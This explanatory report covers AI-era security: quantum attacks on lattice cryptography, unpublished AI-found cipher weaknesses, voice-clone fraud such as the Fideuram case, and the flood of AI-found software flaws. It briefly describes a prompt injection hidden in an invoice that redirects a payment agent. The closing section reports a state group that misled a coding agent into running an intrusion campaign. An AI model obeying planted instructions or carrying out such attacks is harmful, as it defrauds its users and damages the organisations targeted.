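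On 16 November Anthropic shared the results with several of the cryptographers who later formed the 21-member Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack would also need a large quantum computer, on which each operation takes far more resources than on an ordinary one.

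The design of the standards also helps. Anthropic's speed-up comes from increasing the degree, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and increase the rank to become stronger. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's explanation that the computation the attack needs also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank.

Aaronson had been much gloomier hours earlier, when only the main paper's title was known. In the first version of *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really" post-quantum. After reading the paper, he added that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the attack handles rank.

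CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. The algorithm is the first of its kind and uses structure that the most practical earlier attacks did not, which gives researchers a new line to pursue. CIRG does not know whether improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. In a footnote, it also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and run in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held belief that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time.

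Some members of the group had a stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky, for example, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Even so, the group urged users to pick the highest security level they can support and to combine systems with different mathematical foundations. It also asked NIST to standardise alternatives even if they are less efficient. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic called the attack a limited signal that people might find weaknesses in structured lattices in future.

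Others thought the fuss was unjustified. In the days before publication, a rumour spread that a lab had broken RSA-2048, and Elon Musk repeated it, though no lab had claimed this. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asks why Anthropic allowed an uncontrolled cycle of fear and left it to outsiders to reassure people. That is a fair complaint about how Anthropic handled the release, but it does not make the result trivial, since a standard designed to last for decades has to withstand the attacks developed in that time.

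### The discoveries that nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

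Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in The Record's *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice work. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that they did not, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI settled the matter on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

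| Question | Public by 6 December | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, "in recent months" | The exact dates |
| What do they affect? | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | The names and key sizes of the affected algorithms |
| What kind of weakness? | One in the underlying mathematics, unrelated to the lattice papers | The method, and whether it needs a quantum computer |
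| How dangerous? | No immediate threat to the public, according to the labs and officials | What an attack would cost today |
| Who vouches for them? | US agencies, and the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, who called the discovery new and valid | Any paper that outside cryptographers could check |

Several clues suggest that the discovery affects RSA and elliptic curves, but none proves it. Gongora reports that Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was asked what was affected and answered "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography". That is advice on what to replace, and may cover more than the discovery affects. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. They already had reason to do so because of quantum computers.

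The NSA's guidance is weaker evidence than it first appears. The agency tells operators to find and remove several methods widely used on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. But Matishak and Martin point out that none of those methods had been approved for national security systems, and that the NSA does not describe them as broken. The agency even suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

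The agencies described the threat as coming "alongside" quantum computing, which suggests that the weaknesses do more than make quantum attacks more efficient. If an ordinary computer could exploit them, people would have to stop relying on the affected algorithms before anyone builds a quantum computer. The labs seem to take this seriously, since they are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption years earlier than planned.

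The immediate risk to ordinary users still looks small. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse, who knew about the discovery, said people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts and that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. That protection mostly keeps data secret. Ryan reports that systems have been slower to adopt post-quantum signatures, because a future quantum computer could decrypt messages recorded today but could not forge a signature in the past. A weakness usable on today's computers would remove that reason for waiting, since an attacker could forge the signature on a website's certificate or a phone's software update.

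Many connections that use ML-KEM combine it with an elliptic curve method, so an attacker has to break both. If the unpublished weaknesses affect the curve used, these connections depend more heavily on ML-KEM, which is based on structured lattices. Anthropic has lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

### What happens when machines test the assumptions

Cryptographers generally welcome attacks on their systems. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT argues that people with the best AI models should try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it more. A failed attack adds more trust when it was more likely to find a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cipher has a hidden weakness. If a search that would find four in five such weaknesses finds nothing, the chance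 falls to about 2%. If the search would find only one in ten, it falls to about 9%.

If a powerful model fails to break a system despite extensive effort, that is good evidence that the system is secure, provided that others know how extensive the effort was. This is why CIRG asked AI companies to share what they attempted, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks by people carry less weight than they used to, because a model may find a route that human experts overlooked or thought too laborious.

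Where attacks succeed, engineers can now get less warning. Factoring records rose gradually and in public, which gave engineers years to move to longer keys, whereas HAWK lost much of its estimated strength in 60 hours of model time. When two companies independently find weaknesses in the same period, others may be close behind, including some that don't intend to disclose them. The labs make this argument themselves, noting that labs outside the United States are also doing research.

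The public warning may also help attackers a little. In October Chainguard found the PHP flaw after learning only which program to examine. Likewise, anyone with a strong model now knows that some of today's cryptography has a mathematical weakness that AI can find. But silence would have been worse, because millions of organisations cannot change their encryption without being told to, and so many people would have noticed the change that the secret would soon have got out.

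Some people want AI labs to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). A pause would limit how many people know a dangerous method, which matters because stolen notes could do great harm. But it would not remove the weaknesses, and defenders would not know about any others.

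The companies said they would keep testing, restrict access to what they find and add safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop such attacks. Anthropic has told cryptographers which lattice attacks it looked for and did not find. Neither company has published a similar account for RSA, elliptic curves or AES, so the public knows that something failed but not how well the rest resisted attack.

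## Can institutions still tell who and what they are dealing with?

Encryption can keep a phone call to a bank private, but the bank still has to work out who is calling. It can check something the caller knows, such as a password; something the caller has, such as a bank card or phone; or a physical trait, such as the caller's face or voice. Employers, courts and public offices also rely on documents, signatures, official email addresses and a clerk's sense of whether a request looks right. Synthetic voice, video and text weaken some of these checks far more than others.

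### What each check proves

Passwords and security answers work only while they stay secret, and criminals were stealing them in bulk without AI. Biometric Update's *AI fraud drives banks toward biometric identity defenses* repeats an estimate that password-stealing software took more than 1.8 billion logins from 5.8 million devices in 2025.

A biometric check compares a fresh recording or picture with a stored one and accepts anything similar enough. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* limits such a system to accepting one impostor in 10,000. That rate covers only impostors who don't try to imitate the customer, so a bank cannot infer from it how often a cloned voice would get through. For faces, NIST also requires a check that a live person is in front of the camera, not a photograph or a mask. Attackers can also feed fake video directly into the software in place of the camera's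 picture. The certification body Kantara has added detection of this attack to its criteria for identity services, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025) state that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used" and allow other biometrics only together with a physical device. These rules apply to people logging in to US government systems, and banks don't have to follow them.

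Devices also vary in how well they protect a login. Suppose a customer follows a link to a copy of the bank's website and types in a password and the six-digit code from a phone. The criminal enters both on the real site while the code is still valid. AI can write the message that brought the customer there, but the trick is older than AI. A *passkey* prevents it, even if the customer notices nothing wrong. A passkey is a secret key on a phone or security device, which uses the key to answer a login request after the owner unlocks it. The key works only at the web address where the customer set it up, so the copied site, at a different address, gets nothing the criminal can use.

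### The warning about voiceprints

On 22 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that he was terrified that some financial institutions still "accept the voiceprint as authentication". Fortune (2025) reports that he predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'* reports that he said some bad actor would release the necessary tools and that this was coming "very, very soon".

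Voice cloning had already fooled a bank before Altman made his forecast. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox uploaded five minutes of his own speech to a free service from ElevenLabs and used the resulting voice to pass the check at Lloyds Bank, as Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating him, without any AI, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. The new part of Altman's forecast was therefore how many people would try it.

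Lloyds Bank and Bank of Scotland were still offering Voice ID in 2026, three years after Cox's experiment. Bank of Scotland tells customers that a voice is unique, "like a fingerprint". Both banks can use security questions instead if the voice check fails. According to Soha's *Tin vui cho hàng triệu người dùng của một ngân hàng*, VietinBank in Vietnam has recently introduced voice checks for callers on the grounds that nobody can copy a voice exactly.

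Banks had a reason to use voiceprints. HSBC UK (2021) credited its system with stopping £249 million of attempted fraud in a year, while the rate of attempts fell by half. That figure is the bank's own and predates cheap, convincing voice cloning, but the alternative at the time was usually personal questions whose answers thieves could buy. A bank may also run other checks, such as whether the call comes from the customer's usual phone, and outsiders can't see how much it relies on the voice.

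Industry surveys don't show how many banks have moved away from voice authentication. In KPMG's 2026 survey, as summarised by Biometric Update, 32% of banking leaders said they already used AI-enabled biometrics and 72% planned to within three years. That could mean more voiceprints, or fingerprints that never leave the customer's phone, which are much safer.

### How Fideuram lost €95 million

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded Fideuram's chairman to arrange transfers of €95 million, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The table follows the fuller account in La Verità's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp*. The last column lists checks that could have exposed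 each step.

| What arrived | Why it was convincing | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A WhatsApp message to the chairman in the name of Intesa's chief executive, from an unfamiliar number | It asked for secrecy over the purchase of a foreign bank, and leaks had recently ended another Intesa deal | Ringing the chief executive on his usual number |
| A phone call from a prominent lawyer | The chairman knew the lawyer, and the voice sounded like his | Ringing the lawyer's office back |
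| Eleven documents, including a power of attorney with the chief executive's apparent signature | They looked like the paperwork of a real deal | Asking Intesa's legal department |
| A message to Fideuram's head of treasury from someone posing as Fideuram's own chief executive | It announced that the chairman would soon ask for urgent, confidential transfers, and he did | Ringing Fideuram's chief executive |

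None of these steps required breaking into a computer. The last was the cleverest because the instruction that reached the treasury came from the real chairman, so any test of his voice, face or password would have confirmed who he was. La Verità notes that he was a non-executive chairman with no operational role and that it is still unclear who else approved the payments.

Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities. A Chinese bank froze more than €40 million, and investigators seized another €13 million in Portugal. Reuters puts the missing sum at €36 million and La Verità at €39.5 million, part of it converted into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors are not investigating the chairman, who resigned in March.

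How much AI mattered in the Fideuram fraud is unclear, since fraudsters had used almost the same script in Milan before. In 2018 the engineering company Maire Tecnimont lost $18.6 million to fraudsters who used fake emails and a bogus lawyer, and in 2019 the gambling company Sisal lost €5.5 million. The cloned voice let the Fideuram fraudsters impersonate a lawyer their victim knew, which would have been very risky without it. That detail comes from unnamed sources, and Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

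Criminals can also take over a trusted channel. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that a group took over a certified email account at Italy's Interior Ministry and used it to send the financial company Revolut a false request for an investigation. Revolut handed over files on about 700 customers. The company's systems worked, and its staff did what the law normally expects when police ask for records.

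### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows that 22,364 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 were labeled as AI-related, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
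| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and "relative in distress" scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The label means only that a complaint mentions AI. It leaves out victims who never realised they were reading machine-written messages, and the FBI says many victims don't recognise AI's part in investment scams. It can also cover scams that used no AI, because someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme may mention AI in the complaint. There is no earlier year to compare with, and most of these losses involve no impersonation of a particular person. Reported losses from "distress" scams, in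 which a caller may imitate a relative in trouble, were just over $5 million.

The totals also miss harms that are not payments. Some applicants for remote jobs use altered voices in video interviews, and the FBI thinks they usually aim to get inside the employer's network. One large case can also distort the totals. Fideuram's transfers, worth about $108 million, were more than three times what American businesses reported losing in 2025 to email compromise involving AI.

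Taken at face value, the figures show that most reported fraud succeeds without any visible use of AI, but they are too crude to show whether AI's share is growing.

### Can people tell?

In an experiment published in late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people in four groups. Only 12% of those who got a generic message clicked its link, compared with 54% of those who got a message human experts had written for them. Messages from a fully automated AI system also reached 54%, and AI with some human help reached 56%. The groups were too small for the difference between 54% and 56% to be meaningful, but the gap between tailored and generic messages is large. The 2018 forecast that software would make tailored phishing cheap has therefore come true, at least in an experiment.

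Voices are not much easier to judge. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in the journal Scientific Reports in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. Listeners in a study know that some of the voices may be fake, but a frightened parent on the phone has had no such warning. The parent does know the person being imitated, though, and can ask a question that a stranger couldn't answer.

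Training staff to listen for odd pauses or look for bad grammar is a poor investment. The FBI's advice about interviews mentions lips that don't match the sound and coughs that don't match the picture. Those signs help people spot careless fakes, but they will expose fewer as the tools improve.

### Offices built for human-paced requests

Machine-written requests can overwhelm an office even when all of them are honest. Suppose a benefits office can read 100 claims a day and receives 90. If AI tools raise the number received to 150, the backlog grows by 50 claims every working day.

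Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, ended its cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026, after fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports had identified real flaws. This removed the financial incentive to send worthless reports, but honest researchers lost their rewards too. Courts also have to check false submissions. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge fined lawyers $5,000 in 2023 for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Producing a false citation takes seconds, but the other side's lawyers and the judge must then search for a case that doesn't exist.

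Employers face the same problem. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 job applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier. A weak job market may explain part of that rise. Either way, employers can no longer treat a careful cover letter as a sign of interest, because it doesn't take the applicant an evening to write anymore.

The obvious remedies make it harder again to send requests in bulk. An office can charge a fee, limit each person to a few requests or demand proof of identity, but these measures burden honest applicants who have little money or no passport. Limits per person also require a reliable way to tell people apart, so an office can't control volume this way without first solving the identity problem.

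### When an agent acts for the customer

An AI agent that shops or pays bills may work in a browser where its owner has already logged in. The bank's checks then all correctly confirm the password, the phone and the customer, but the bank can't see who chose the payee.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to pay a plumber, and a criminal has hidden an instruction in the invoice for any AI system that reads it to use a different account number. If the agent obeys, the bank sees a customer making an ordinary payment. Banks also look for suspicious behaviour, such as typing at an inhuman speed, but this helps less when honest customers use software too. Criminals are also becoming harder to spot. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes fraud that uses a voice like a familiar customer's and typing at a normal pace.

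Under NIST's concept of *authentication intent*, a person must do something deliberate, such as pressing a button, each time they log in, so that malicious software can't quietly use their credentials. But one press can open a session in which an agent makes twenty payments. A bank could instead give the agent its own limited access, for example to pay existing payees up to £200, and have the customer approve anything else on a screen showing the payee's name and the amount.

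Asking people for too many approvals would defeat the purpose of asking. NIST no longer accepts logins in which the user compares two codes and taps to approve, because attackers sent repeated requests until some people approved one just to stop the interruptions.

The evidence on AI agents is thin. The FBI has no category for payments made by a hijacked agent. According to a J.P. Morgan article quoted by Biometric Update, 60% of surveyed financial institutions have no dedicated response plan with investigation tools for fraud carried out by agents.

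### Which assumptions are broken?

A familiar voice on an incoming call no longer shows who is speaking, and a voiceprint alone should not be enough to open an account. Fluent, well-informed writing is no longer a sign that the sender is genuine or has made any effort. Better training or a stricter setting will not make these assumptions reliable again.

Checking a request through a separate channel still works. Calling back takes a few minutes, provided that the number comes from the institution's own records and not from the message. It is harder to get a junior employee to call a chief executive about a deal that is supposedly secret and urgent. Fraudsters rely on employees' reluctance to make that call, so the callback rule has to apply to everyone, including the chairman.

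Meeting customers in person prevents fraud by cloned voice or fake video, but not by forged papers, and the branches and travel make it far more expensive than checking remotely. Stricter remote checks also shut out real customers. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Pushes Banks to Rethink ID Verification* (2026) repeats a story that Pope Leo XIV called his Chicago bank from Rome to update a phone number and couldn't satisfy its checks, and that the bank allegedly cut him off. NIST recommends that biometric systems reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. At 5%, a bank that received a million genuine calls a year would reject 50,000 of them.

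Of these measures, passkeys offer the most protection for the effort, because they are easy for customers to use and stop copied websites however persuasive the message was. They would not have protected Fideuram, where authorised people made the payments. Most passkeys also rely on P-256, the elliptic curve that Google and Mozilla plan to drop. Banks must also let customers back in when they lose their phones. If a caller can replace a lost passkey by answering a few personal questions, criminals will call the help desk instead of attacking the passkey.

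## Are attackers or defenders gaining more?

A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who write the software and the people who attack it. Which side gains more is a question about the *offence-defence balance*, a term from military studies for how much each side has to invest to win.

Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people in computer security use "offense-defense balance" to mean how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do, how open a country is to coercion, or how difficult attacking is. AI could move these in different directions, for instance by making break-ins more common but each one less damaging. Lohn doubts that declaring a winner is useful, because technology and policy should favour defenders more in either case. That is sensible advice for governments, but a hospital deciding how fast to patch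 its systems still needs to know whether its own risk is growing.

### The case for each side

Defenders can search for flaws first. A software maker has the source code and can run a model over it before release, when it can fix a flaw once and no customer has to install a patch. Defenders can also search at a scale that few attackers could afford. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and that Google itself had found 401 of the 433.

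When fuzzing tools came into wide use, security specialists feared that attackers would find flaws faster, and attackers did. Software makers then ran the same tools on their own code, and fuzzing became a routine defence. In their report on Mythos, Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzing tools and expect the models to become a routine defence too, after a difficult transition. The comparison is imperfect because fuzzing tools find crashes but don't write exploits, which language models can do.

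*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) sums up the usual arguments that attackers are gaining more. Defenders have to stop every exploit, because an attacker needs only one that works. Fixing a flaw costs more and takes longer than exploiting it, particularly in hospitals. Attackers can rerun an unreliable AI tool when it fails, but a defender's tool can cause an outage when it fails, for example by breaking a payroll system. Attackers also benefit from unmaintained software, such as old versions of PHP that never got an official fix.

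To test whether those advantages decide the outcome, the same paper's researchers entered AI agents in contests where each team attacks its opponents' machines while protecting its own. They counted a defence as successful only if the protected services kept running, as real defenders must ensure. On that measure, the difference between the agents' success at defending and at breaking in was not statistically significant, a result the researchers call near-parity. There may have been too few contests to detect a larger difference, and each contestant looks after a handful of machines rather than ten thousand. The result still counts against the idea that attackers must win when both sides use AI.

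Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of international security, argued in 2017 that "the attacker needs only one way in" is too simple. As *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises her argument, the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs to build and run an organisation with the necessary skills, and those costs differ from one organisation to another. On this view, each organisation has its own balance, and Google's may be improving while a small-town water company's gets worse.

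### A product with 20 flaws

Suppose a product has 20 serious flaws and an attacker finds five at random. If the makers have already fixed four of the 20, each flaw the attacker finds has a 16 in 20 chance of still being open, so the attacker has 5 × 16/20 = 4 open flaws on average. If the makers have fixed 16, the average falls to 5 × 4/20 = 1.

An average of one open flaw is less comforting than it sounds, because one is enough to get in and some attackers will have two or three. The last column of this table gives the chance that the attacker has at least one.

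| Flaws fixed, out of 20 | Open flaws the attacker holds on average | Chance of holding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 12 | 2 | 95% |
| 16 | 1 | 72% |
| 19 | 0.25 | 25% |

Most of the safety comes from the last few fixes, so a maker that goes from four fixes to 12 has done a great deal of work but is only slightly harder to break into.

Better models help both sides search for flaws. In the next table, the makers and the attacker each find the same number of flaws, independently and at random. The middle column assumes the makers fix everything they find, and the last column assumes they have enough staff to fix only four.

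| Flaws each side finds | Open flaws the attacker holds, if makers fix all they find | Open flaws the attacker holds, if makers can fix only four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 12 |
| 20 | 0 | 16 |

The middle column follows the pattern that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019. Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that attackers benefit when both sides invest a little more from a low level, and defenders benefit when both invest heavily. In this column, the attacker gains until each side finds half the flaws, then loses those gains as both find the rest. In the last column, the attacker keeps gaining throughout. In this example, whether better models eventually favour defenders depends on how fast people can fix the flaws the models find.

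Some of what the example leaves out helps defenders. Two people searching with similar models will probably find many of the same flaws. If the attacker's five flaws include the four that the makers have fixed, the attacker is left with one instead of four. There is some evidence of such overlap. Several teams found the PHP flaw within weeks of one another. As of September 2026, Anthropic's public records included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

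Flaws also differ in value. An attacker may need to combine two or three, so fixing one can make the others useless. Defenders can also catch an intruder who has got in. In March 2026 the NCSC found that AI models attacking a network tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They also report that companies which monitor networks for customers have used AI to cut investigations from hours to minutes. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

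Other omitted factors help attackers. Customers have to install a fix before it protects them. Programmers also keep adding code, so the number of flaws does not stay at 20. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that AI assistants now write throwaway applications whose flaws never appear in any public database. Attackers can also use stolen passwords or a persuasive phone call, even when a product has no flaws.

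### Finding has outrun fixing

On 22 May 2026, six weeks after the start of Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

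Public records of serious flaws also rose. Epoch AI counted the flaws recorded at 21 large organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Extra spending on looking for flaws may explain part of the rise.

The largest companies have fixed flaws in similar quantities, though not easily. Oracle's July update contained 1,449 fixes, up from 309 a year earlier. At Microsoft, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 "important" flaws in April alone in SharePoint, which many offices use to share documents. A Microsoft manager told engineers that they were in "a mad dash" to catch up, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt.

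Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, are much further behind. Anthropic itself searches their code and keeps a public tally. This table gives the figures for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
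| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. Anthropic says that human review is the slowest step and that the company has not had the capacity to report all the flaws it has confirmed. In May, several maintainers said they were overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, is much harsher. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger (the itemised list behind the tally) and just 15 new fixes in the two months since September, numbers it calls "damning".

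KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two sets of figures and found both correct. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, whether or not they replied, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". This choice greatly affects the trend. Anthropic's count was 421 in early September, so by that measure maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in two months. Over the same period, the models produced almost 12,000 new candidate flaws.

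VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates in the ledger, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that Anthropic had already listed under another entry. The ledger had two duplicates in September and about 1,700 in November, and Garrity takes this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. But the company had been reporting some flaws twice, which is a nuisance for volunteers but isn't evidence about rivals or attackers.

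Garrity's criticism of quality is stronger. Among flaws that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, and maintainers 51.3%. That is much weaker agreement than the 89% Anthropic reported in April between Claude and hired reviewers. By November, curl's maintainers had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They decided that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and had not yet assessed the other nine. Outside firms have confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but they have reviewed only a sixth of all findings, so that rate can't be applied to the rest.

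curl's maintainers have changed their rules in response to the flood of reports from all sources. Since 26 October they have accepted less serious flaws only as public reports, so that more people can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell into that group, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The change also lets attackers read about those flaws before a fix exists, a risk the maintainers accept for minor ones.

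Defenders do much better when people check reports properly before sending them, or fix their own code. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it checked and reported. In May, Anthropic said that companies had used its security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. In a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, AI systems found and patched flaws in real open-source projects unaided. The last column of the 20-flaw table, in which makers can never fix more than four, is therefore too pessimistic for organisations with staff and money.

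The backlog is also less dangerous than its size suggests, because an unfixed flaw on Anthropic's list harms nobody until an attacker finds it too.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

Known flaws are usually counted by CVE records, which give each flaw a public reference number. VulnCheck counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while KIberblick reported 48,150 for all of 2025.

VulnCheck also lists the flaws that someone is known to have exploited. The number added to that list in 2026 has stayed near 1.4% of the number of new records. Even at a steady percentage, administrators have more exploited flaws to deal with as the number of new records grows, since 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*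 (2026). By mid-November 2026 it had recorded 1,363, which is 54% more, with seven weeks of the year left.

Most of that increase seems to be recent. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The last row of this table is the November total minus those 495.

| Period | Newly recorded exploited flaws | Per month |
|---|---|---|
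| 2025 | 884 | 74 |
| January to June 2026 | 495 | 83 |
| July to 13 November 2026 | 868 | about 195 |

If the counts are comparable, the rate at which attackers began using new flaws more than doubled around the time models better than Mythos Preview appeared. They may not be comparable, because VulnCheck could have added older cases late or widened its sources. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several such lists, had only 674 entries for the first eight months of the year. The jump needs to be explained before anyone relies on it, but it makes last summer's calm conclusions look out of date.

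Other conclusions from the summer have also become outdated. In June, FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 records for the whole year and a steady workload for people who patch live systems, Help Net Security reported. By November, the record forecast was already off by a third.

VulnCheck's 1.4% is the number of flaws first seen in use during a period divided by the number published in that period. It is not the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw, because they often use flaws that are years old. Record-keeping also inflates the number of published flaws, as some organisations have been adding old flaws to the records and more organisations may now issue reference numbers. Zero Day Clock therefore does not divide one count by the other. The percentage can stay level or fall while attackers become more active.

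Measures of how quickly attackers exploit flaws differ. According to Garrity, the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Bloomberg that the average had fallen from 72 hours to 24. According to KIberblick, CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which a public proof of concept existed began within 48 hours of its publication. These companies measure from different starting points and track different flaws, so all three figures could be right.

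Garrity's data also contain two signs that attackers had not sped up by June. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Attackers began exploiting about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in earlier years.

Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. By November the equivalent figure for flaws credited to Anthropic was two out of 442. Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others. But researchers reported most of these flaws so that the makers could fix them, and if that works, attackers will use few of them. Criminals don't register the flaws they find with AI, so the comparison is weak evidence about criminals' use of AI.

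### What AI has done in real attacks

Anthropic detected the best-documented attack in September 2025 and disclosed it in November, attributing the group responsible to the Chinese state with high confidence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group built a control program around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 technology, financial, chemical and government organisations. It scouted targets, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted what it stole, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

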